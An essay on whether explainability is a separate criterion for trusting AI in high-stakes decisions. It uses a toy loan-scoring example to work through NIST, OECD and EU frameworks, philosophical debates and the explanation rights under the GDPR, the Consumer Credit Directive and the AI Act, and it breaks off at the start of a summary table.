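# Explainability as a Separate Criterion for Trusting AI in High-Stakes Decisions

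## What explainability is and how it differs from accuracy, fairness and security

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for an AI system's outputs truthfully and in a form that a particular person can use. It matters most where an output can seriously affect someone's life. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives loan applications, jail sentences and medical diagnoses as examples. Many systems in these fields use rules that machine learning software fitted to past cases, not rules that a programmer wrote. People can measure how often such a rule gives the right answer without knowing how it reaches that answer.

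Explainability is a different property from accuracy, fairness and security, though it usually appears in lists with them. A toy example illustrates the difference.

### A small lending system

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with three rules. An applicant gets 2 points for every €1,000 of monthly income, loses 3 points for each open loan, and loses 4 points if the home address lies in a postcode that the lender has flagged. The lender approves at 3 points or more. Someone who earns €3,000 a month, has one open loan and lives in a flagged postcode scores

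6 − 3 − 4 = −1

and the lender refuses. Neither the applicant nor the staff at the counter can see this arithmetic. They see the word "refused". The same person at an unflagged address would have scored exactly 3 and got the money, but nobody could work that out from the result.

A decision is fully automated if the refusal letter goes out without anyone looking at the case. If a member of staff sees the result first and can accept or overrule it, that reviewer makes the decision with the system's help. European law deals with the two situations in separate provisions, as Langenbucher sets out in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*. In practice, they differ in who needs the reasons. A reviewer needs them because someone who sees only "refused" can only go along with it or guess. Under full automation, the applicant needs them because only the applicant is in a position to notice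 an error in the case, and can't do so without the reasons.

### Why people cannot see the reasons

A system is opaque when people cannot find out why it produced a given output. Opacity can come from secrecy, a lack of expertise or the system's complexity, and addressing one of these causes may not help with the others.

The lender's rules are short, but the system is opaque because the lender keeps them secret. Such secrecy can have legal backing. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its commentary *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* that trade-secret law may protect source code and datasets, and it generally does not expect companies to publish them.

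Whether an explanation is clear depends partly on the reader's expertise. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an OECD essay that gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's, points out that a judge or a regulator may be lost in an account that a data scientist finds clear. Such a reader needs someone to translate the account into terms they understand, and publishing more material does not help.

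Complex models are hard even for experts to understand. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, with a very large number of learned weights, and the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that one can always print out every weight and intermediate value of such a network. The printout would accurately record how the network produced its output, but it would be useless for all but trivial problems. If the lender replaced its three rules with a network of a million weights and published them all, the applicant would understand the decision no better, even though the model was no longer secret.

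### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Official bodies do not use the terms transparency, explainability and interpretability consistently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why it did so, including what the output means to the user. The OECD's definition of transparency includes disclosing that AI is in use and how developers built and trained the system, while explainability means enabling the people affected to understand how an outcome came about.

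Machine-learning researchers mostly use "interpretable" in another sense, for a model whose own rules a person can read and follow, such as a points system or a short decision tree. Langenbucher contrasts such models with post-hoc explanations, where a second method explains the output afterwards and the model itself stays unreadable. This sense of "interpretable" is easier for an assessor to use, because they can check it by trying to read the model.

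The lender's model is interpretable in that sense, so the lender could explain each decision in a sentence, but it currently explains none. A website notice reading "we use automated scoring" would add a little transparency, but the refused applicant would still not know that the postcode lowered their score by 4 points.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one output, for example that the applicant lost 4 points because of their address. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, for example that everyone in a flagged postcode loses 4 points, the same number that €2,000 of monthly income adds. The applicant will probably ask for a local explanation, but anyone looking for discrimination needs a global one, since a single refusal cannot show a pattern. Sheh and Monteath call the two kinds "justification" and "teaching", and find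 that researchers have largely neglected the second.

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the same output of the same model can be explained in many ways. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant either "you would have got the loan at an unflagged address" or "you would have got the loan with an income of €5,000". The first explanation may lead the applicant to call a lawyer, and the second to look for a better-paid job.

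### Trust and trustworthiness

People often defend explainability by saying that it makes users trust a system. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the psychological evidence and finds it mixed. Some experiments showed more trust after an explanation, others showed no effect, and in one, too much information eroded trust. These mixed results are understandable, because an explanation can reveal a fault. An applicant who learns about the postcode rule may well trust the lender less, and would have good reason to.

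Kästner and colleagues therefore separate trust, which is an attitude that a person has, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. On their definition a system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if two conditions hold:

- the system works properly in that context;
- the person would be justified in believing so, if he or she came to believe it.

People may trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. A judge may put great faith in a risk-assessment tool that is racist, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that works well. Because the second condition refers to a person, the same system can be trustworthy to one user and not to another. For example, the engineer of a new cancer detector may understand it in detail, while the engineer's friend, an oncologist, has no insight into it.

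Explanations matter for the second condition because an accurate one can give a person grounds for believing that the system works. A survey in which users report feeling more confident after reading an explanation is poor evidence of explainability, since a smooth but false explanation might produce the same feeling.

### Accuracy, fairness and security

Under the international standard that NIST adopts, accuracy is how close results are to the true values or to values accepted as true. For a lender, it is how well the score separates people who repay from people who do not. Fairness means that the system does not put any group at an unjustified disadvantage. NIST acknowledges that standards of fairness vary between cultures and may change with the application. Security means protection against unauthorised access and use, including attempts to corrupt the training data or steal the model.

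The lender could replace its points with a large neural network that predicts repayment better, has the same error rates for every group the auditors compare, and keeps out hired attackers. If a refused applicant then asked why, the branch manager could not find the answer in any of the test reports. Accuracy and fairness scores describe the system over thousands of cases, and a security test describes its defences, but none of them gives the reason for a single decision.

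The same problem arises in medicine. Suppose an oncologist uses a detector that is right for 95 patients in 100, equally accurate for men and women, and well protected against tampering. The oncologist still has no way to judge whether a particular patient is one of the other five. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes a milder case, in which a system detects abnormal blood glucose. A correct alarm is of limited use to a patient who cannot tell from it what to change.

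Conversely, Langenbucher points out that a person can fully understand how a decision was made and still consider it unfair or unlawful. If the lender published its three rules, the postcode rule would be just as harsh, but much easier to find. NIST notes that a transparent system need not be accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to establish whether an opaque one is.

Explanations, like decisions, can be accurate or inaccurate, which causes further confusion. Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy, which is whether the judgment was correct, from explanation accuracy, which is whether the stated reason reflects what the system did. The lender's letter might, for example, give the open loan as the reason for the refusal. The loan did lower the score by 3 points, but an applicant who paid it off because of the letter would still score only 2, and the lender would refuse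 again. The letter would be misleading even if the original refusal was sound, in the sense that the applicant would have defaulted.

### Where the main frameworks put explainability

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019), the group made "explicability" one of four ethical principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. The guidelines also set out seven more practical requirements, which list fairness and technical robustness separately but place explainability under transparency. According to a summary, *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the need for explicability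 depends on the context and on how severe the consequences of an error would be, and where an explanation is unavailable, other measures such as traceability and auditability may take its place. The guidelines are not binding, but EU legislators recalled the seven requirements in the preamble to the AI Act of 2024 and mentioned explainability by name under transparency.

The OECD's member governments adopted the principles in *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) a month after the expert group published. The Recommendation has since been revised twice, and the current text dates from 3 May 2024. Explainability appears in a heading here, as Principle 1.3, "transparency and explainability", between 1.2, which includes fairness and privacy, and 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. The wording is softer than the heading, because organisations should provide plain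 information on the factors and logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful". The next item, on information that lets people challenge an output that harms them, doesn't include that qualification, although a general proviso about context and the state of the art covers both.

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023. Version 1.0 is still in use, though a revision is under way, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) records. Explainability is not on that list, so the passages on fairness look more likely to change than those on explainability.

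Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Accuracy comes under "valid and reliable", while security and fairness each have an entry. Unlike the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, NIST separates transparency from explainability, grouping it with accountability instead. NIST calls both accurate but opaque systems and secure but unfair ones undesirable. The framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so it sets no pass mark for explainability.

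More detail is in the report by Phillips and colleagues, which NIST published in final form in September 2021 under the number IR 8312. They accept that some AI systems may need no explanations. For those that do, they propose four principles:

- **Explanation.** The system supplies some evidence or reason for its output or its process. This principle sets no standard of quality, and the lender's bare "refused" fails even so.
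- **Meaningful.** The intended recipient understands the explanation. "Score −1, threshold 3" might do for the lender's analysts and would baffle most applicants.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects how the system arrived at the output. Phillips and colleagues noted that established measures existed for decision accuracy, while researchers were still developing them for explanations.
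- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. Suppose an applicant has just moved from abroad and enters a foreign postcode. The lender's list of flagged postcodes does not cover it, so the system subtracts nothing and returns a score that looks like any other.

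## Deciding whether explainability needs its own test

The main frameworks list explainability alongside accuracy, fairness and security, but an assessor can't tell from the list alone what to do with it. Suppose the lender switches to the neural network, and it passes its accuracy, fairness and security tests. Someone still has to decide whether to test it for explainability as well, and what should happen if it fails.

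People who call explainability a separate or independent criterion may mean any of three things:

- **Distinct.** Explainability is a different property from accuracy, fairness and security.
- **Not inferable.** Good results on the other criteria do not show that a system is explainable.
- **Irreplaceable.** Good results on the other criteria cannot make up for a lack of explainability.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Having equal sides and having equal angles are different properties of a triangle, but anyone who has measured the sides doesn't need to measure the angles. The size of a car's boot does need its own measurement, because a buyer can't work it out from the fuel consumption. Even so, many buyers would accept a small boot in a car that is cheap to run, whereas few would accept missing brakes.

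If explainability cannot be inferred from a system's other test results, the assessor needs to test it separately. If strong results elsewhere also cannot make up for poor explainability, that test needs a minimum threshold. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether other strengths can compensate, as they can for a car's small boot but not for its bad brakes.

The lender's network has good test reports but its refusals are unexplained, which already shows that explainability is a distinct property and can't be inferred from test results. An assessor also can't assume that an accurate system must be opaque. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that looked for a clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability and did not find one.

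There is a serious objection even to calling explainability a distinct criterion. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature supplies it. This objection is fair when a model is only required to be "understandable". It is weaker when the requirement specifies who an explanation is for and what it should help them do. For example, an assessor can show loan refusal letters to fifty applicants and count how many can say what would have got them the loan.

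### Results without reasons

Most critics of an explainability requirement accept that explainability is a distinct criterion but argue that it can be replaced. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019 using examples from medicine. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials later proved them wrong.

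In the passage that Buijsman quotes, London concluded that when people know little about the underlying causes, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can leave diseases undiagnosed and expose patients to unnecessary tests. Some critics call the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out to answer that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

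The drug examples depend on the fact that a drug can be effective even when no one can explain how it works, so they support the view that explainability is distinct and not inferable. They do count against "irreplaceable", but it is unclear how far they apply beyond medicine. A doctor can usually see whether a patient's pain goes away, but a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers have also yet to discover how lithium works, whereas the lender chose which data to use and could explain why.

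Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the medical argument a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. An oncologist may therefore believe the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system calculates, even if no human could follow the calculation. The evidence that the system is reliable comes from outside it:

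- developers compare its outputs with known solutions and with experimental data;
- they check that the results do not depend on some quirk of the model;
- there is a record of past successes and failures;
- experts in the field judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that a post-hoc explanation would give better grounds for trust. Suppose a second program draws a decision tree meant to show how the lender's network works. The manager has no more reason to believe the tree than the network, since the second program may have left out a variable or grouped the cases badly. This is a good argument for checking explanations, but less clearly one for doing without them. Durán and Jongsma later add transparency to their signs of reliability and call it necessary but not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require transparency.

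Their conclusion also might not be enough to defend opaque systems. They hold that reliability justifies believing a result, which is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first. Explaining how the algorithm reached its result would not settle their disagreement, so they need to deliberate with or without an explanation. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) remain more worried about opaque systems, but they point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that this gap between justified belief and justified action is general. It therefore can't be a special argument for explainability.

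Krishnan's second argument is more practical. People want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and they may be able to achieve that directly. The lender could compare refusal rates between groups without reading the model's rules. If the rates differ, there are techniques for correcting the bias that don't require anyone to understand the model. An assessor persuaded by this argument would test for discrimination rather than explainability.

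That works for every purpose that has its own direct test. Comparing refusal rates may well show that people in some districts fare worse, but a refused applicant cannot learn from the comparison what lowered their score, and people want explanations partly to find that out.

### Whether people meet the same standard

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer who has "a bad feeling" about an application may be reacting to the applicant's accent without knowing it. In a 2019 paper that Durán and Jongsma summarise, Zerilli and colleagues reject two assumptions behind many demands for transparency: that AI must meet a higher standard than people, and that anyone can effectively inspect how people decide. If both assumptions are false, a strict explainability requirement for machines applies a double standard.

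Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, develop the comparison with an example from the courts. When an American appeals court reviews a trial judge's decision, it checks whether the stated reasons are sound and whether the judge made a legal error. It doesn't try to find out what really moved the judge, who may be a former prosecutor sympathetic to the police. Babic and colleagues call what actually moves someone a motivating reason, and what counts in favour of an action a normative reason. They argue that people subject to automated decisions are entitled only to normative reasons. In their view, a reliable model whose results can be justified in this way deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

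The trial judge, however, has to write an opinion that the losing side can challenge line by line, while the lender's network returns only the word "refused". Treating the two alike would mean asking the lender for written reasons. Those reasons could mislead if someone supplies them afterwards without knowing what drove the result. The lender could defend almost any refusal by pointing to an open loan, even a refusal that was based on the postcode.

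Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open algorithm for allocating donor organs to show that understanding a system need not create trust in it. The algorithm is fair except that it cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. Anyone who read it would trust it less, as an applicant might on learning of the postcode rule. But the example also gives a good reason to want explainability. Someone reading the algorithm would find the rule in a minute, while someone who only compared outcomes would first have to think of sorting patients by the colour of their cars.

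The double-standard objection doesn't apply to someone who demands reasons from people as well. Vredenburgh (2022) does so in *The Right to Explanation* and extends the argument to any opaque bureaucracy whose fairness depends on people being able to look after their own interests. A bank whose staff refused loans without giving reasons would do as badly on this standard as one that used a neural network. Buijsman adds that human explanations, though imperfect, are useful because other people can judge them and decide whether to agree. Giving and following reasons takes a lot of effort, and people would probably have stopped doing it if it didn't help.

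So the objection affects how high to set a threshold but doesn't change whether a test is needed. A sensible baseline is the process the system replaces. If the lender's officers used to give applicants reasons, even poor ones, applicants lose something with a network that provides none.

### From an accurate system to a good decision

London and the other critics assume that a more accurate system leads to better outcomes. Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but denies that greater accuracy ensures better ones. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the decision after seeing the system's output, so the decisions can differ in accuracy from the outputs.

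Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose the network is right about 90 applications in 100, and a reviewer who cannot see its reasons overrules 20 of its outputs more or less at random. About 18 of those were right and 2 were wrong. Of the 80 that the reviewer lets stand, about 72 are right. The lender ends up with

72 + 2 = 74

correct decisions, 16 fewer than the network would have made alone. Now suppose that the reviewer can see the reasons, uses them to catch 6 of the 10 errors, and wrongly overrules 2 correct outputs. The total is then

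90 + 6 − 2 = 94.

Real reviewers do not overrule at random, but experiments have found people both ignoring accurate advice and following bad advice.

Reasons also help people correct mistakes after the decision. Some errors are easy to diagnose without them. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, anyone could guess that the moon's colour and shape had caused the error. Many errors are subtler, and some are not errors of fact. A loan applicant may agree with everything in the file and still object that an open loan with a perfect repayment record should not count against anybody. The applicant can raise that objection only if they know that open loans count.

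The argument is weakest in its evidence that explanations help. Buijsman admits that in most experiments the usual kinds of explanation helped little or not at all, although a few studies with explanations designed for the task had better results. Nor did the usual kinds make participants better at predicting what the system would do. Buijsman infers that these explanations never gave people real understanding, so the experiments are little evidence of what understanding would achieve. That inference is reasonable, but it means the benefit of good explanations is still mostly a prediction.

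Even so, the argument strongly supports "not inferable". An assessor who has only the accuracy score of 90 cannot tell whether the lender will end up with 74 correct decisions or 94. The argument supports "irreplaceable" much more weakly, as Buijsman concedes. If an opaque system leads to better results despite the problems with reliance and correction, someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain. Suppose the network gets 90 decisions right with reviewers who hardly ever intervene, and the old three rules get 85 when careful staff apply them. On outcomes alone, the lender should keep the network. Buijsman expects such successes to be hard to achieve where reviewers must either follow the output or actively disagree with it, but does not rule them out.

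### What better outcomes leave out

Courts let defendants speak even when the evidence is so clear that nothing they say could change the verdict. Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, conclude from such practices that a fair procedure involves more than reaching the right result often enough. If they are right, the refused applicant may be entitled to reasons even if the network makes better decisions than people would.

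Vredenburgh gives the fullest account of the basis for that claim. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and schools used its scores when deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

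In Vredenburgh's terms, the teachers had lost the means of informed self-advocacy, which includes the abilities to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, plan how to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Applicants who know the lender's original rules could protest against the postcode rule, delay applying until after a pay rise, or notice that a clerk had mistyped their postcode. They can do none of this if they know only that the lender uses a score, however accurate it is.

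Vredenburgh counts the protection of an interest as a right only if the interest is weighty, widespread and under threat, and explanations would protect it better than the alternatives. The burden this imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement. The right holds only against hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. Such institutions owe people both a causal explanation, for example that a loan applicant lost 4 points because of their address, and a normative one, in this case why the lender thinks an address is a good reason to deduct points.

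Two related arguments support the same conclusion by appealing to other values. Buijsman reports Vaassen's view that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Lazar argues that AI systems create and intensify power over people, and that such power must be legitimate as well as beneficial. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2024) describes Lazar's publicity requirement, under which the people who authorise a power must be able to find out whether those who hold it are using it properly. A system that always produced the best outcome could still fail that requirement.

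Only these arguments directly support "irreplaceable", because they would hold even if the network never made a mistake. But they don't make explainability quite like brakes, since Vredenburgh's conditions allow for cases where explanations are too burdensome or something else protects people equally well. Buijsman notes that a published account of a system's goals, error rates and known biases would give people grounds for objecting to the system as a whole, without any explanation of its inner workings. This would partly address Lazar's concern, but it would not help the applicant with the mistyped postcode, who has no objection to the system as a whole.

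Durán and Jongsma reply to the argument from autonomy. Suppose a medical system recommends only the treatment that prolongs life the most, but the patient would rather suffer less. They argue that the lack of options, not the system's opacity, restricts the patient, and that a ranked list of treatments with their risks would solve the problem. This seems correct for the medical case, but a loan applicant gets a yes or a no and has no list to choose from. It is hard to see what other than reasons for the decision would let that person plan.

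### Whether a right to explanation asks too much or delivers too little

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) sort critics of a right to explanation into those who think it demands too much and those who think the available explanations achieve too little. Taylor belongs to both groups.

The first complaint about a general right to an explanation is that it would require far more transparency than people expect from service industries, public policy or even good science. Karlan and Kugelberg take this furthest, denying that any such right exists, though they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes. According to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary from their research group, MINT, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

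Taylor asks what an explanation must contain to be worth having. People want explanations to check decisions for fairness, protect their autonomy and spot wider social harm. For this they need to know the difference makers, the factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. Under the lender's original rules, the postcode was a difference maker for the refused applicant, but the open loan was not, since paying it off would still have left the score too low. Taylor doubts that anyone can reliably extract this information from an opaque system.

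Taylor also thinks that asking a system for its reasons treats it as a rational being. In a passage available on downes.ca, Taylor compares this to asking a cloud why it rained. But the applicant can instead question the people who run the lender. They decided to use the network, and the applicant can fairly ask them why a difference in scores should settle who gets a loan.

According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo argue that ordinary people can't be expected to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly, because doing so takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. Grote and Paulo would rather have independent institutions establish that a system is safe, much as regulators do for medicines. Taylor, similarly, would assess outcomes instead of seeking explanations. Huang and Grote object that all these proposals leave out the individual's agency. Certifying the lender's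 network might protect applicants as a group but still leave one of them unable to discover an error in their file.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, however, that even an approximate explanation can improve a doctor's working understanding of a system and help the doctor justify a decision. If that is right, whether an explanation provides too little depends on what the reader needs it for.

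Neither complaint removes the need for a test. If explanations often fail, there is more reason to check whether a particular one works. But the complaints are a reason not to set the threshold so high that no complex system could meet it. Buijsman similarly argues that nobody can yet properly explain the most complex systems, so a rigid requirement would ban them from every high-risk use, including those where they would do good.

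### Explaining the system and explaining the decision

Scientists still do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, and Babic and colleagues cite it as proof that people can trust what they don't understand. Yet a doctor can explain the decision to prescribe it without knowing how it works, by saying that the patient has a headache and the drug has a long record of relieving headaches.

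Robbins argued in 2019 that the demand for explanation should apply to the decision, not to the person or machine that makes it. Building on this idea, Buijsman proposes that an opaque system may support a high-stakes decision as long as people can explain the decision without referring to the system. For instance, the system might suggest which tests a doctor should run, while the doctor makes the diagnosis from the results.

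The lender could similarly use the network only to pick out files in which a payslip seems to be missing, and have a member of staff complete each file and apply the three original rules. The points would then explain any refusal in full, and nobody would need to know how the network picked out the file. But if the network recommends "refuse" and the member of staff signs, an honest explanation of the refusal has to include an explanation of the network. Under full automation, the network's output is the decision, so explaining the decision means explaining that output.

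This fits Blackman's review of the medical debate. Blackman finds the case against autonomous black-box systems compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explainability.

The distinction can be abused, because staff who have seen a "refuse" output can usually find a respectable reason for it. An assessor can check for this by giving the same files to staff who haven't seen the network's output. If they often approve applications that their colleagues refused, the colleagues' stated reasons probably don't explain the refusals, and the network needs a test after all.

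How demanding the test should be depends on the stakes and on what other protections the person has. If a network sorts the lender's post by department, a mistake delays a letter by a day, and testing the network's explanations would be a waste of money. If a hospital has good evidence that an opaque dosing system leads to better results for patients, it has a strong reason to use the system even if it does poorly on explainability, provided that doctors can still explain the treatment and its risks. The lender's automated refusals should have to meet a firm minimum standard of explainability, because applicants may have nowhere else to go, the lender never finds out which refusals were wrong, and the applicant is often the only person who could spot the mistake.

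## Establishing who is owed which explanation under the law

The moral case for a minimum standard of explanation is strongest for decisions like the lender's automated refusals, and the law already requires parts of one. An assessor can turn that law into a list of what each person involved in a decision must be told, when, and in what form. Most entries depend on what the decision was about, whether a human made it, and where the person lives. Suppose the lender operates in an EU country.

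### Whether a human made the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, points out that the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may refuse applications this way only if automation is necessary for a contract with the applicant, another law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on a contract or on consent, applicants can give their view, contest the decision and insist that a person look at the case.

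The lender can't avoid these rules by having someone click "confirm" on every score. The 2017 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, not a token review. The assessor therefore needs evidence of what staff actually do, such as how long they spend on a file and how often they depart from the score.

It is harder to tell who made a decision when the score comes from another company. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplies scores to banks. When a rejected loan applicant asked how it had weighted the data, SCHUFA withheld the weights and replied that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the applicant might get no explanation, since the bank doesn't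 know how the bureau calculated the score and the bureau could say it had decided nothing. If the lender bought its scores, the assessor would need a separate entry for the bureau.

### What a refused applicant can find out

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, the lender must tell applicants in advance that it uses automated decision-making. Under Article 15(1)(h), an applicant can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The lender normally has a month to reply.

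For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found her creditworthiness too low. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company behind the check had actually applied to her data. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, quotes the court's requirement that the explanation be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible".

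Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets that requirement, so the lender could not comply by sending an applicant the million weights of its neural network. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much different data about them would have changed the result. For example, the lender could tell an applicant, "At an unflagged address you would have scored 3 and got the loan."

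The company had also refused to disclose its method because it was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law also can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. An assessor should therefore check that the lender can produce both a short explanation for the applicant and a complete record for a regulator.

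BEUC infers that an explanation must be detailed enough for people to recognise a possible breach of their rights and decide whether to complain. The judgment supports this for rights under the GDPR. BEUC argues that the same standard applies to the AI Act, which uses similar words, but the court did not rule on this.

### When a reviewer makes the decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation mainly concerns fully automated decisions. If a reviewer seriously considers the network's output and then refuses the loan, the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h), even if the output was the main reason. Two newer EU laws reduce this gap.

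The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Because a directive takes effect through national laws, the assessor has to read the law of the country where the lender operates.

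The AI Act covers more than credit decisions. Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system owes the explanation, not the company that built it. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk uses. Article 86 sets no deadline for providing the explanation.

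The lender's network would count as an AI system under the AI Act. The three original rules might not, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive have no such exclusion, so the lender would still have to explain its refusals if it replaced the network with handwritten rules.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

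The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the requirements for Annex III systems were postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment's effect on the right to an explanation is less obvious.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act as a whole still applies from 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most duties of the companies that build or use them. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives the same date.

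Two other provisions make it doubtful whether the right has any effect yet. Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, but Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, has been postponed. Under Article 111(2), in the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that started using its network in 2026 and did not significantly change its design could argue that it will never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

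The second provision seems the stronger obstacle, because it expressly limits the whole Act. An assessor should record Article 86 as formally applicable but probably without practical effect until December 2027. This uncertainty matters little for consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It matters more to a job applicant whom a reviewer rejects based on the output of CV-sorting software. The Consumer Credit Directive doesn't cover jobs, and the GDPR may not help if the reviewer really made the decision.

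### What the reviewer and the authorities need

*Article 13* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, also requires companies that build high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must describe its purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must describe its technical means of explaining an output only "where applicable", so the company need not provide a separate explanation tool.

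*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, concerns human oversight. The system must enable reviewers to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for putting this duty on the companies that build systems, because the work setting also causes the bias. The lender's staff may understand the risk and still approve every score because they have two minutes per file.

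Authorities can ask for more than applicants can. A data protection authority may demand whatever information it needs for an investigation. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can obtain the documentation that the Act requires. They request it through the market surveillance authority, which supervises compliance with the Act. The lender would then have these duties under EU law:

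| Recipient | What they are owed | When | Basis and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
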